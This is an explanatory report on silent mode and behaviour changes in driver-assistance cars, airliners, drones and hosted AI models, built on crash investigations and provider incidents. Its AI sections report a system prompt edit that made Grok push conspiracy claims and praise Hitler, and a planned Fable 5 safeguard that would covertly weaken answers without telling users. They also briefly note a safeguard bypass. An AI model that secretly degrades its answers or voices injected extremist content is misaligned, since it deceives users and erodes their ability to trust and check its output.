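# Detecting silent behaviour changes in autonomous systems with sparse logs

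## What makes a behaviour change silent

Cars, aircraft, drones and AI services can change how they work while someone is relying on them. For example, a car may stop steering but keep holding its speed, or the AI model behind a website may start giving shorter answers. Usually a light, a chime, a log entry or a notice from the manufacturer signals the change. A change is silent when there is no signal, or when the signal appears only where the person who needs it cannot see it. Users, engineers and accident investigators then have to use other evidence to work out whether a change happened, when, and why.

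A *mode* is a configuration of a system that determines which functions are active and how the system responds to inputs. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997), an early paper on the subject, gives the example of a universal remote control. In video-recorder mode, the mute button has no effect on the television, and because the remote has no display, the user has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

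### A car with two functions

A car might have two functions, speed control and lane centring, that can be on or off separately. Speed control, which makers sell as adaptive cruise control, holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The car therefore has four modes: both functions on, speed control alone, lane centring alone, and neither. A mode transition is a change from one mode to another. The driver can cause one by pressing a button, and the car can cause one when its camera loses the lane markings. A function is disabled when the car has it but it currently produces no output, whatever the reason.

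UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for many countries, divides the states more finely in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that help with steering and speed together while the driver supervises. Such a system is "off" when it cannot assist. It is "on" when the driver has asked for help, and it is then either active, meaning that it produces control output, or in stand-by, meaning that it does not. Lane centring in stand-by is therefore on but not steering, and a log field that records only "on" does not distinguish it from active lane centring. When only steering or only speed control remains, the car drops from level 2 to level 1 on the automation scale of the standards body SAE International.

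Dropouts are common. AAA, the American motoring association, drove five cars for 1,708 miles on busy Los Angeles highways for its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025). Lane centring, speed control or both deactivated 57 times, about once every 30 miles or 85 minutes. The true rate may be higher because AAA counted only the events that its test drivers marked by pressing a button, and the drivers may have missed some.

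### One dropout from three positions

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second. The lane is 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.8, which leaves 0.9 metres on each side. After four seconds, the lane markings fade and lane centring goes into stand-by just as the road begins to bend. The car's heading now differs from the lane's by one degree, so it drifts sideways at 28 × sin 1°, or roughly 0.49 metres a second, and a tyre reaches the line a little under two seconds later. The driver steers back, the markings reappear, and lane centring resumes. The log records only the speed and the state of speed control, once every ten seconds, so it doesn't show that lane centring was interrupted.

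| Time | State of the car | Dashboard | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Both functions active | Two green icons | 100 km/h, speed control on |
| 4 s | Lane centring enters stand-by | One icon turns grey | No row |
| 6 s | Tyre reaches the line | One icon grey | No row |
| 7 s | Driver steers back | One icon grey | No row |
| 9 s | Lane centring resumes | Two green icons | No row |
| 10 s | Both functions active | Two green icons | 100 km/h, speed control on |

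The signal a driver gets when steering assistance stops depends on the make. Hyundai's manual page *Lane Following Assist operation* describes an indicator light that blinks and turns grey, and the only warning sound it mentions is for hands off the wheel. Nissan's 2025 Leaf manual describes two chimes, a warning message and indicators that go out. UNECE requires the car to notify the driver immediately when it detects that it has exceeded a design limit, but lets the maker choose between visual, audible and haptic signals. A sound or vibration becomes compulsory when a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking and the driver is not steering, which in the example happens two seconds after the dropout.

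A driver can miss a grey icon without being careless. AAA observed that drivers may not notice deactivation alerts, particularly when they are looking at the road. UNECE does not let a car's driver-monitoring system count looking at the instrument panel as paying attention, so drivers who follow the rules are the most likely to miss the icon.

The log in the example contains only two rows, at 0 and 10 seconds, and they are identical. A sparse log samples rarely, records only certain triggers, or leaves out the variable that names the mode. This one samples rarely and has no field for lane centring. Adding only the field would not have helped, because it would have read "active" in both rows. Sampling ten times a second without the field would have produced about a hundred rows, all with the same speed and with speed control on. If the log had also included the steering angle, those rows would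 have shown the driver's correction, but an investigator could read that as a tired driver steering badly. The event data recorder, the unit in a car that saves a few seconds of data around a crash, records only certain triggers. It would hold nothing here because there was no crash.

An outside investigator has the log, the driver's account and whatever the maker chooses to supply. The driver will honestly say that the car was steering, and nothing in the log can disprove it. Regulators have at least discussed this gap. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* includes a British proposal of 17 September 2024 to add driver-assistance data to DSSAD, the recorder that UN rules prescribe for automated driving.

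### Three kinds of silence

A change of mode or behaviour is silent if it is *unannounced* (the system does not notify the user), *unlogged* (the log does not contain it) or *undisclosed* (the maker or operator does not tell outsiders about it). A change can be silent in one of these senses and open in the other two, so it matters which one applies.

A behaviour change can be silent because it is unannounced, unlogged or undisclosed. If lane centring stops with no light or sound, but the log records the time and cause and the maker shares that record with anyone who investigates, the change is unannounced but logged and disclosed. If the maker releases software that makes lane centring give up earlier in bends and tells owners and the approval authority, but the log has no field for the software version, the change is unlogged but announced and disclosed. If a chime sounds and the log is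 complete, but the maker keeps the log in a format no one else can read and declines to explain it, the change is undisclosed even though the driver knew about it. These problems need largely different fixes, since a louder chime doesn't help an investigator and an extra log field doesn't warn the driver in the two seconds before the car reaches the line.

The grey icon is a borderline case. The maker announced the change, and the log might even show that the icon lit. "Poorly announced" describes the change more accurately than "silent", although the driver may be no better off.

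### Switches, drift and faults

When lane centring drops out, the system switches from one mode to another at a definite moment. Drift is a change of behaviour without a change of mode, so even a perfect record of modes would miss it. For example, if the camera's bracket works loose over several months, the car may ride a few centimetres closer to the left-hand line each month. Lane centring stays active throughout, and a log field that reads "active" is correct. Momentary lapses can also happen without a change of mode. AAA's testers recorded 151 cases of inadequate lane centring while the function was on, more than twice the number of deactivations. These ranged from driving off-centre to steering out of the lane towards other vehicles.

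A discrete switch may also be either intended by the designers or caused by a failure. Nissan's Steering Assist cancels when the windscreen wipers have run at high speed for more than about ten seconds, and when the car cannot detect the lane markers properly for some time. Ford lists a turn signal, light pressure on the steering wheel and merging lanes among the conditions in which its Lane Centering may not work correctly. These are all ordinary driving conditions, and most reflect known limits of the design. UNECE treats design limits and failures separately. When a system detects that it has passed a design limit, it goes to stand-by and notifies the driver. When it detects a failure, such as a blocked or misaligned sensor, it ends its assistance, gradually if that is safe, and switches to off if the failure affects the whole system. The driver may feel the wheel go slack in both cases,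 and the two may also look the same in the log unless it records the cause as well as the state.

The system may also have limits that the car cannot detect. UNECE allows these if the maker documents them and justifies to the approval authority why they do not reduce safety. Past such a limit, the system can stay active outside the conditions it was designed for. No transition takes place, so there is nothing to announce or log.

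### Why the missing entry matters

A silent change most immediately affects what the supervisor does next. Andre and Degani list three things a person needs in order to predict a machine's next move: a complete model of its states and transitions, the ability to sense the events that trigger them, and a way to keep track of the current state. They use an incident from Degani's own driving to show that a person with a perfect model can still lack a way to track the state. Degani had set the cruise control at 40 mph on a wet night, then pressed the accelerator and driven at 60 for about ten miles. By the exit ramp he had forgotten the cruise control, and nothing in the car indicated that it was engaged. He lifted his foot to coast, but just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and the car sped into an intersection, which was empty.

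The analysis gives this car five states, from fully manual to fully automatic. In one, the cruise control is switched on but has no set speed. In another, it is engaged and the driver is overriding it with the pedal. The switches are in the same position in both states, but when the driver lifts off the pedal, the car slows down in the first and holds its set speed of 40 in the second. Even a driver who understands how cruise controls work can't tell from the switches which to expect, and neither can an investigator who has only a log of switch positions.

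Real drivers often lack the complete model as well. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 people about a car with automated steering and speed control both on. Of these, 46% expected that a driver who overrides the steering by turning the wheel must then control the speed too. The researchers checked the owner's manuals of nine brands and found that the speed control stays on in all nine, while the steering switches off in five. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so most respondents were confident, whether right or wrong. Many had never used such a car, so the survey is weaker evidence about owners. But *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, reports a similar pattern among users. Most believe that their system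 tolerates small steering corrections without deactivating, whether or not it does. A driver who wrongly believes this can turn lane centring off by nudging the wheel around a pothole and never suspect it.

The missing entry also bears on responsibility. Under UNECE's rules the driver stays responsible in every mode, but the mode at the time of a crash still matters legally for the maker, who must notify the driver, end assistance controllably and signal failures. If the log records neither the dropout nor the alert, no one can tell whether the driver ignored a warning or the car gave none. The mode also determines which crashes count as a "safety-critical occurrence", which UNECE defines as a collision with injury or airbag deployment while the system or the feature concerned is on. Stand-by counts as on, but a system that has failed completely goes to off. As worded, the definition therefore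 covers a crash shortly after an ordinary dropout but not one shortly after a total failure.

A safety test result applies only to the configuration tested. AAA had dealers calibrate each car's sensors and install the latest software before the drive, so its figure of 30 miles between deactivations describes those versions, and an update could raise or lower it. UNECE provides for this with an identifier that the manufacturer assigns to the software relevant to approval. If the software changes but the identifier does not, or if no one logs the identifier, nobody outside the company can tell whether a car on the road still has the software that passed.

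### Hosted models and agents

The same problems arise with hosted AI models, which run on a provider's servers and are used over the internet. Users send and receive text but never hold a copy of the model. Their own logs typically contain the requests, the answers and the model's name. Users can't see what the provider runs under that name, and the provider can change it without changing the name.

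An AI agent is a program that lets a model take actions as well as answer questions. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or editing a file, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the job is finished or someone stops it. The transcript of these steps corresponds to the car's log. An agent's functions can also drop out separately. An agent that loses its search tool halfway through a job may keep writing answers from information the model already has, much as the car keeps holding its speed. A reader who sees only the final answer gets no indication of the loss, not even one as easy to miss as the car's grey icon.

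### Reconstruction and detection

Silent changes create two tasks. One is reconstruction, which means working out afterwards, from the log, the device and the surrounding circumstances, which mode the system was in at a certain moment and what moved it there. The investigator has time and can use evidence from both before and after the change. In the example, dashcam footage of the car's path between 4 and 9 seconds, if there is any, would help to establish when the dropout happened.

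Detection happens while the system is running, so it can use only past data. An alarm in the car would have to detect from the car's motion that no one is steering, and do so in well under two seconds to be useful. A faster alarm has to react to weaker signs, which also appear when nothing has changed. An alarm that sounded falsely once every ten minutes would have done so about 485 times in AAA's 81 hours of driving, compared with 57 real deactivations.

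## How vehicles and aircraft change mode without the operator noticing

Lane centring can stop because the car loses the lane markings, as in the example of the bend, or because of something the driver does. There are good figures for the second case because US regulators spent more than two and a half years examining Tesla crashes.

### Steering off, speed control still on

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car centred in its lane. Autosteer resists when the driver turns the wheel. If the driver turns it with more than a set force, Autosteer cancels but the cruise control stays on.

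The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), excludes 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 111 of the remaining 467, the vehicle left the road after the driver inadvertently disengaged Autosteer.

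NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 of the 111 crashes in more detail. These come from a batch that investigators examined using onboard video, event data recorders and vehicle logs. In some, the driver's steering exceeded the threshold and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, intermittent steering inputs were enough to change the car's heading. In 43 of the 55, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. The other 56 come from a later batch that NHTSA judged mainly from Tesla's narratives. NHTSA lists no deaths among the 111.

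The label "inadvertent" is an inference. A log can show that the driver applied torque and that Autosteer cancelled, but a driver who meant to take over and then steered badly would leave much the same record. NHTSA writes only that the driver "may have" deactivated Autosteer unknowingly. The figures also leave out drivers who cancelled Autosteer by accident, noticed and steered on without crashing, so the 111 crashes cannot be used to calculate the risk per override.

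Design and the driver's beliefs both affect how long such a mistake lasts. The rival systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. In a Tesla, Autosteer stayed off until the driver switched it on again. Many people in the survey described earlier expected speed control to end when the driver overrides the steering. Someone who believes this and feels the car still holding its speed has reason to conclude that automated steering is still on.

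In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, about two million vehicles, and told NHTSA that the software remedy would improve warnings and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened a new query to check whether the remedy worked.

Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) describes Automatic Collision Evasion, which arrived in September 2026 on cars with Tesla's newest computer and a subscription to Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's more capable driver-assistance system. If the driver seems to have switched FSD off by accident and a collision is imminent, the car can switch it back on, which is itself a mode change the driver did not ask for. During the manoeuvre, the accelerator is muted and light braking does not cancel it, so a driver who wants control back has to turn the wheel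 firmly. The car chimes when it returns control.

The accelerator can override Autopilot too. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a driver whose Tesla killed a 76-year-old woman in her Texas home had pressed the pedal all the way down. The driver in the 2019 Florida crash that killed Naibel Benavides also had a foot on the accelerator.

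### Control given up in the last second

Autopilot can also end without the driver cancelling it. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit first-responder and road maintenance vehicles on controlled-access highways. On average, Autopilot aborted control less than one second before the first impact. In most of the crashes a forward collision warning came on immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

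Few drivers can see a hazard, understand it and brake in under a second, so any useful response had to begin earlier. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA had detailed data for eleven of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars registered hands on the wheel in all eleven. Four of the drivers had received no visual or audible alert during the period of Autopilot use that preceded the crash.

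Futurism wrote that the finding called into question the crash reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had circulated in Autopilot's defence. The worry is that if Autopilot switches off half a second before a crash, a company can truthfully say that the system was not engaged at impact, and people will take this to mean that the driver was steering.

The timing alone does not show that anyone designed Autopilot to abort just before a crash. NHTSA gives no cause for the aborts, and several ordinary explanations are possible. Braking ends Autopilot, and in the wider set of crashes many drivers who braked did so in the last second. Emergency braking is a separate function and may displace Autopilot when it intervenes. Autopilot may also abort when it detects, too late, that it cannot handle the scene. The record is also evidence against concealment, since NHTSA could time the aborts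 and treated all 16 as Autopilot crashes. Showing intent would require other evidence, such as code that ends Autopilot because it predicts a crash, or engineers' messages giving the reason.

Tesla's counting rule removes much of the motive for having Autopilot switch off just before a crash. Tesla wrote in its 2020 *Impact Report* that it counts any crash in which Autopilot was deactivated within the five seconds before impact. InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* quotes the same rule and a second one that counts every crash in which the car's alert indicated that an airbag or other active restraint had deployed. Tesla applied the five-second window to FSD in its November 2025 safety report. The news article *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* quotes Tesla's reason, to capture cases "where the system aborts on its own shortly before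 impact". A crash that Tesla learns of therefore stays in its statistics even if the system aborts one second before impact. Tesla may not learn of every crash, because its telemetry has gaps.

The window may still be too short. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds, and argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. Of the 55 override cases that NHTSA examined closely, 43 fell within five seconds, so a five-second rule could miss up to 12 if cancelling Autosteer counts as deactivating Autopilot. Those crashes are also the most likely to look like ordinary driver error, because a longer gap makes the human appear to have done more of the driving.

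### Poor visibility that the car does not detect

A car can lose much of its ability to drive without changing mode. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways while the driver supervises, and it relies on cameras to see the road. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust can blind a camera while the software keeps producing steering commands.

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and developed a degradation detection system to go with the change. The system has to recognise from camera images that visibility has become too poor, and alert the driver in time to respond. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for the time from the obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it, from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. A delay at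 any step can leave the driver too little time to respond, and if the system never recognises the poor visibility, it gives no alert.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured, and names six more recent incidents for analysis. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes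 of the same kind, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Nine crashes are weak evidence of how often this happens in a fleet of that size. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. It also covers only crashes, so it does not show how often the system detected fog or glare and warned the driver in time.

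Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to the July letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which makes it easier to miss. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and how it tested the effect on safety. The letter does not give Tesla's reasons, but a common reason for softening an alert is that it goes off too often. NHTSA also asks about updates since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real cases.

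Tesla's general position is that the driver supervises at all times. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval, describes escalating warnings to an inattentive driver, followed by a controlled stop if the driver does not respond. These measures would not help an attentive driver who does not know that the cameras can no longer see the road. The dossier also reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather or lighting, so they cannot show how FSD performs in fog or glare. In its letter, NHTSA lists public statements by Tesla, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they are accurate.

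Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. Outsiders can follow little of the investigation. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

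### Fallback modes

Sometimes a mode change is a safety measure. If a small drone loses its pilot's radio signal, the flight software switches after a short time-out to a failsafe mode that the owner chose beforehand. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, can make a multicopter return to its launch point or land where it is.

The pilot may be confused when the signal returns because, according to ArduPilot's documentation, the aircraft stays in the failsafe mode until the pilot selects a flight mode again. Suppose the link drops for two seconds while the pilot's switch is set to "loiter", in which the drone holds its position and responds to the sticks. The drone turns for home. When the link recovers, the switch is still set to "loiter", but the drone doesn't respond to the sticks. A pilot who saw no message may think the aircraft is faulty. If status messages travel over the same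 link as the commands, the outage that triggers the failsafe also blocks the message announcing it.

The log often records a mode change even when the aircraft does not announce it to the pilot. *Data Comets* (Saffo, Leventidis and colleagues, 2020) presents a viewer for logs from PX4, another open-source autopilot, whose log of a five-minute flight can exceed 30 megabytes. The viewer's timeline marks switches between flight modes.

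Fallbacks can also fail to happen. In *PGFUZZ*, Kim, Ozmen and colleagues turned 56 rules from the documentation and source code of three autopilots, including ArduPilot and PX4, into logical formulas. A typical rule is that a failsafe must start when a reading passes a limit. Their program then varied commands, settings and simulated conditions, looking for inputs that brought the vehicle closer to breaking a rule. It found 156 previously unknown bugs, and the developers acknowledged 106 of them. Changing configuration settings alone was enough to trigger 77% of the violations, so a pilot who has read the manual may still be wrong about what the drone will do because of a setting changed weeks earlier. These were simulator tests designed to find violations, so they don't show how often failsafes fail in flight.

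Mode changes also go unnoticed in airliners, which have more modes and better-trained operators. On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The radio signal that normally guides the descent was out of service, and the aircraft was too high. According to the NTSB's 2014 accident report, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode called flight level change, apparently to get down faster. But the altitude set in the autopilot was 3,000 feet, above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb and the engines sped up. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

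That last action changed the mode of the autothrottle, the system that moves the thrust levers to hold a speed. In flight level change, when the pilot pulls the levers back by hand, the autothrottle goes into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and no longer controls speed. The autothrottle was still switched on, but the protection that normally activates it when the aircraft flies too slowly does not work in HOLD. HOLD appeared on the main flight display, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The speed fell through the target of 137 knots to little more than 100, and a low-speed alert sounded only about ten seconds before impact. The crew tried to climb away too late, and the tail struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

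The flight data recorder captured the change in the autothrottle's mode, and a display showed the new mode as a word, so "poorly announced" describes the change better than "silent", as it does the grey icon. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018, by contrast, software moved the tail with no mode indication at all. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's handling of the descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to go around. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and said Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described that complexity inadequately. Boeing disagreed that the automation had contributed, and pointed to its long safety record.

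### Why operators miss the change

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied cockpit automation at Ohio State University, had described this kind of accident nearly twenty years earlier in *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* (1995). They started from the older idea of a mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Such errors are simplest when only the user can change the mode, as with the remote control that has no display. Aircraft automation can also change mode because it has reached a target altitude, because a protection has triggered, or as a side effect of an input made for another purpose. The pilot's typical error is then failing to notice the change and step in. On flight 214, the pilot pulled back the levers to reduce thrust and changed the mode as a side effect.

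Their evidence came partly from an experiment they published in 1994. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated flight containing events designed to expose gaps in their understanding of the flight management system and their awareness of its current mode. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but had problems in unusual situations where they had little time, which rarely arise in ordinary flying.

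In a 2007 study in *Human Factors*, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots checked basic flight readings, such as speed and altitude, far more than the indicators of the automation's mode. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to notice modes that had changed automatically. Some looked at the indicator but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. A bigger or brighter indicator would help only in cases where the pilot did not look at it.

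This explains only part of flight 214, because the crew also missed the airspeed, the kind of reading that the pilots in the simulator did watch. According to the NTSB, the pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would control the speed, and people have less reason to check something they think a machine is handling.

Drivers have far less training than pilots, and experiments suggest that telling them about a system's limits is not enough. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each drove for 30 minutes with highly reliable automation that they were supposed to supervise. Then the car in front pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed with their eyes on the object. Reminders to supervise had kept their eyes on the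 road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. The researchers concluded that these drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

The result resembles what NHTSA found in the first-responder crashes, where the cars registered hands on the wheel but the drivers did not act. It is limited as evidence about the road because each driver met only one staged surprise, on a track, where people may trust that nobody will let them come to harm. But owners get more than the half-hour of flawless driving that preceded the surprise, and a longer spell without trouble would probably strengthen the expectation.

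In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Callum Mole and colleagues (2020) studied how drivers respond when automated steering fails. In a driving simulator, the automation steered through bends and then began to steer wrongly, by a small or a large amount, without any alert. Drivers reacted more slowly to mild failures than to severe ones, and more slowly when they were also doing a mental task. Reaction times varied widely, both between drivers and for the same driver. A model fitted to the data predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. A mild failure gives the driver more time before the car leaves the lane, but some of that time passes before the driver notices the failure.

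## How hosted AI models change under an unchanged name

Drivers and pilots who miss a mode change can still notice physical signs, such as a drifting car or falling airspeed. A user of a hosted AI model sees only text, which varies from one answer to the next even when nothing has changed, because models usually choose their words partly at random.

Several parts of a provider's system, together called the serving stack, shape each answer. A company's program sends a question to an endpoint, the address at which the provider serves one named model. The provider's software may add a system prompt, or standing instructions, before the question. A safety classifier, often a smaller model, checks the request for forbidden subjects. A router chooses which servers, and sometimes which model, will produce the answer. The chosen model computes the answer from its weights, the billions of numbers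 that training produced. It may first generate reasoning text, up to some limit, and may call tools such as web search. The provider returns the answer under the model name the company requested.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what providers disclose, points out that AI governance rules mostly apply to a model's weights, although many changes after release happen in other parts of the stack.

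### Aliases and snapshots

A hosted model's name can be a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, names one fixed version. An alias, such as gpt-5, is a name that the provider can point to a different version at any time. Aliases are convenient because a customer's software keeps working and gets improvements without anyone editing it. But a customer who tests an alias in March may be relying on a different model in May.

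The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered an alias called deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months, or about one every two months. DeepSeek disclosed the changes in its public release notes, but a customer's log that recorded only the requested name would contain "deepseek-chat" throughout.

Asking for a snapshot removes this problem but not the others. The model name returned with an answer is only the provider's claim, and the provider can still change the system prompt or make the filter stricter without changing the weights.

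### What can change behind the name

The most drastic change is to replace the weights, as DeepSeek did. A provider can also keep the weights but store them less precisely, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the memory needed by three quarters and makes the model cheaper to run, but the rounding slightly shifts the scores from which the model picks each next word. If two candidate words score 12.31 and 12.29, an error of 0.03 can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Hosts that serve other companies' models rarely publish their settings. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, but Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same model. A customer who gets different answers from the two hosts therefore can't tell whether precision is the reason.

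System prompts are only text, so they are easier to change than weights. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which modified system prompts went live in Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and attribute them to rogue employees or bad updates. In February, the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, an unauthorised edit led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July, an update that was live for 16 hours made Grok echo extremist posts, and it praised Hitler. xAI said the July fault was independent of the underlying language model. In each case the company explained the change only after users had publicised the answers. After the May incident it began publishing Grok's prompts, which helps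 outsiders as long as the published prompt is the one in use.

Providers also use system prompts to fix problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on its claude.ai website. Developers whose programs use the model through the API do not get that prompt, so the same model can handle the same conversation differently on the website and through the API.

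The two models in that document, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, have identical weights, so comparing them also shows how much safety classifiers matter. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that divert risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 84.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards.

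Anthropic has changed those classifiers repeatedly since releasing Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It withdrew the model on 12 June under a US export-control order and restored it on 1 July under the same name with a new classifier. According to Alberto's *Fable is Back*, Anthropic had trained this classifier to block a safeguard bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The company later adjusted the biology filters so that Fable 5 could help more with clinical tasks, as it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. By then, the fallback for diverted requests had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Smaller adjustments are harder to follow. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after Fable 5's release but got a normal answer shortly afterwards.

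Routing can also go wrong by accident. In August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected under 1% of requests until a routine load-balancing change made it worse. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs degraded 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak and went undetected for weeks. Anthropic's account, published that September, helps explain the delay. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had consistently bad results while others saw nothing wrong. Two other faults overlapped with this one and produced different symptoms. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, as many users had suspected it did.

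The reasoning budget limits how much working text a model generates before it answers. A smaller budget makes answers faster and cheaper, but often worse on hard problems. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default setting in Claude Code, its coding agent, one of several changes that led to complaints. But more reasoning doesn't always help. On Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, Fable 5 did best at "high" effort rather than the top setting, "max".

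A hosted model's behaviour can change through its tools or through retrieval, the search for documents that the model then uses, even if its weights stay the same. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it had switched off web browsing in ChatGPT because the feature could reproduce the full text of web pages. GPT-4 kept its name but could not browse the web there until OpenAI restored the feature in September. Retrieval results can also change without anyone deciding to change them, because web pages and company documents change every day. If the log holds the question and the answer but not the retrieved passages, nobody can tell afterwards whether a different answer came from the model or from a different document.

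### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Most of these changes were silent because of a mistake or because nobody thought to mention them, but in June 2026 Anthropic designed a safeguard so that users would not see it act.

Anthropic had kept its previous Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking ability. Fable 5 was the first model of that class to be released generally, and its extra classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). When one of these triggered, the user saw that the answer came from Opus 4.8. The 319-page system card also described a safeguard against requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as help building LLM training software or designing machine-learning chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the launch announcement omitted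 this category.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording of the passage, which Anthropic replaced within days. Fable 5 would keep answering rather than switch to another model, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by one of three methods, none of them visible to the user. Anthropic could modify the prompt before the model processed it, or add steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers that push the model's internal computation in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trained weights that alter behaviour without changing the main weights. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi), the document said the methods would have minimal effect on anything except frontier model development.

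Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened around 30% of their answers. The share would have been smaller for organisations that sent more traffic. Customers could not check Anthropic's estimate, because nothing in an answer showed that it had been weakened.

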